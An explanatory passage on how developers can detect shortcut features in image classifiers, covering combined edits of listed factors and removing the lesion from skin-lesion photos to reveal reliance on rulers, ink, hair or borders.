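The model's answer changes only when both marks are removed. If removing one mark still lowers the score, that drop would reveal the problem. But if the score stays the same until both marks are gone, a single edit would miss it.

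Sixteen factors make 120 pairs and many more groups of three or more, so testing every combination is rarely practical. The developer can start by editing all the listed factors at once. If the answers change much more than they did after single edits, the developer can test smaller combinations to find which factors are responsible.

Another useful test is to remove the object and leave the rest of the image. According to *CAMEO*, earlier researchers found that skin classifiers stayed accurate even after the lesion had been removed from the photographs, which suggests that the classifiers were using rulers, ink, hair or borders. This test can reveal shortcuts that nobody had listed. The edit also has to hide the lesion's outline, because its size and shape could reveal the diagnosis.
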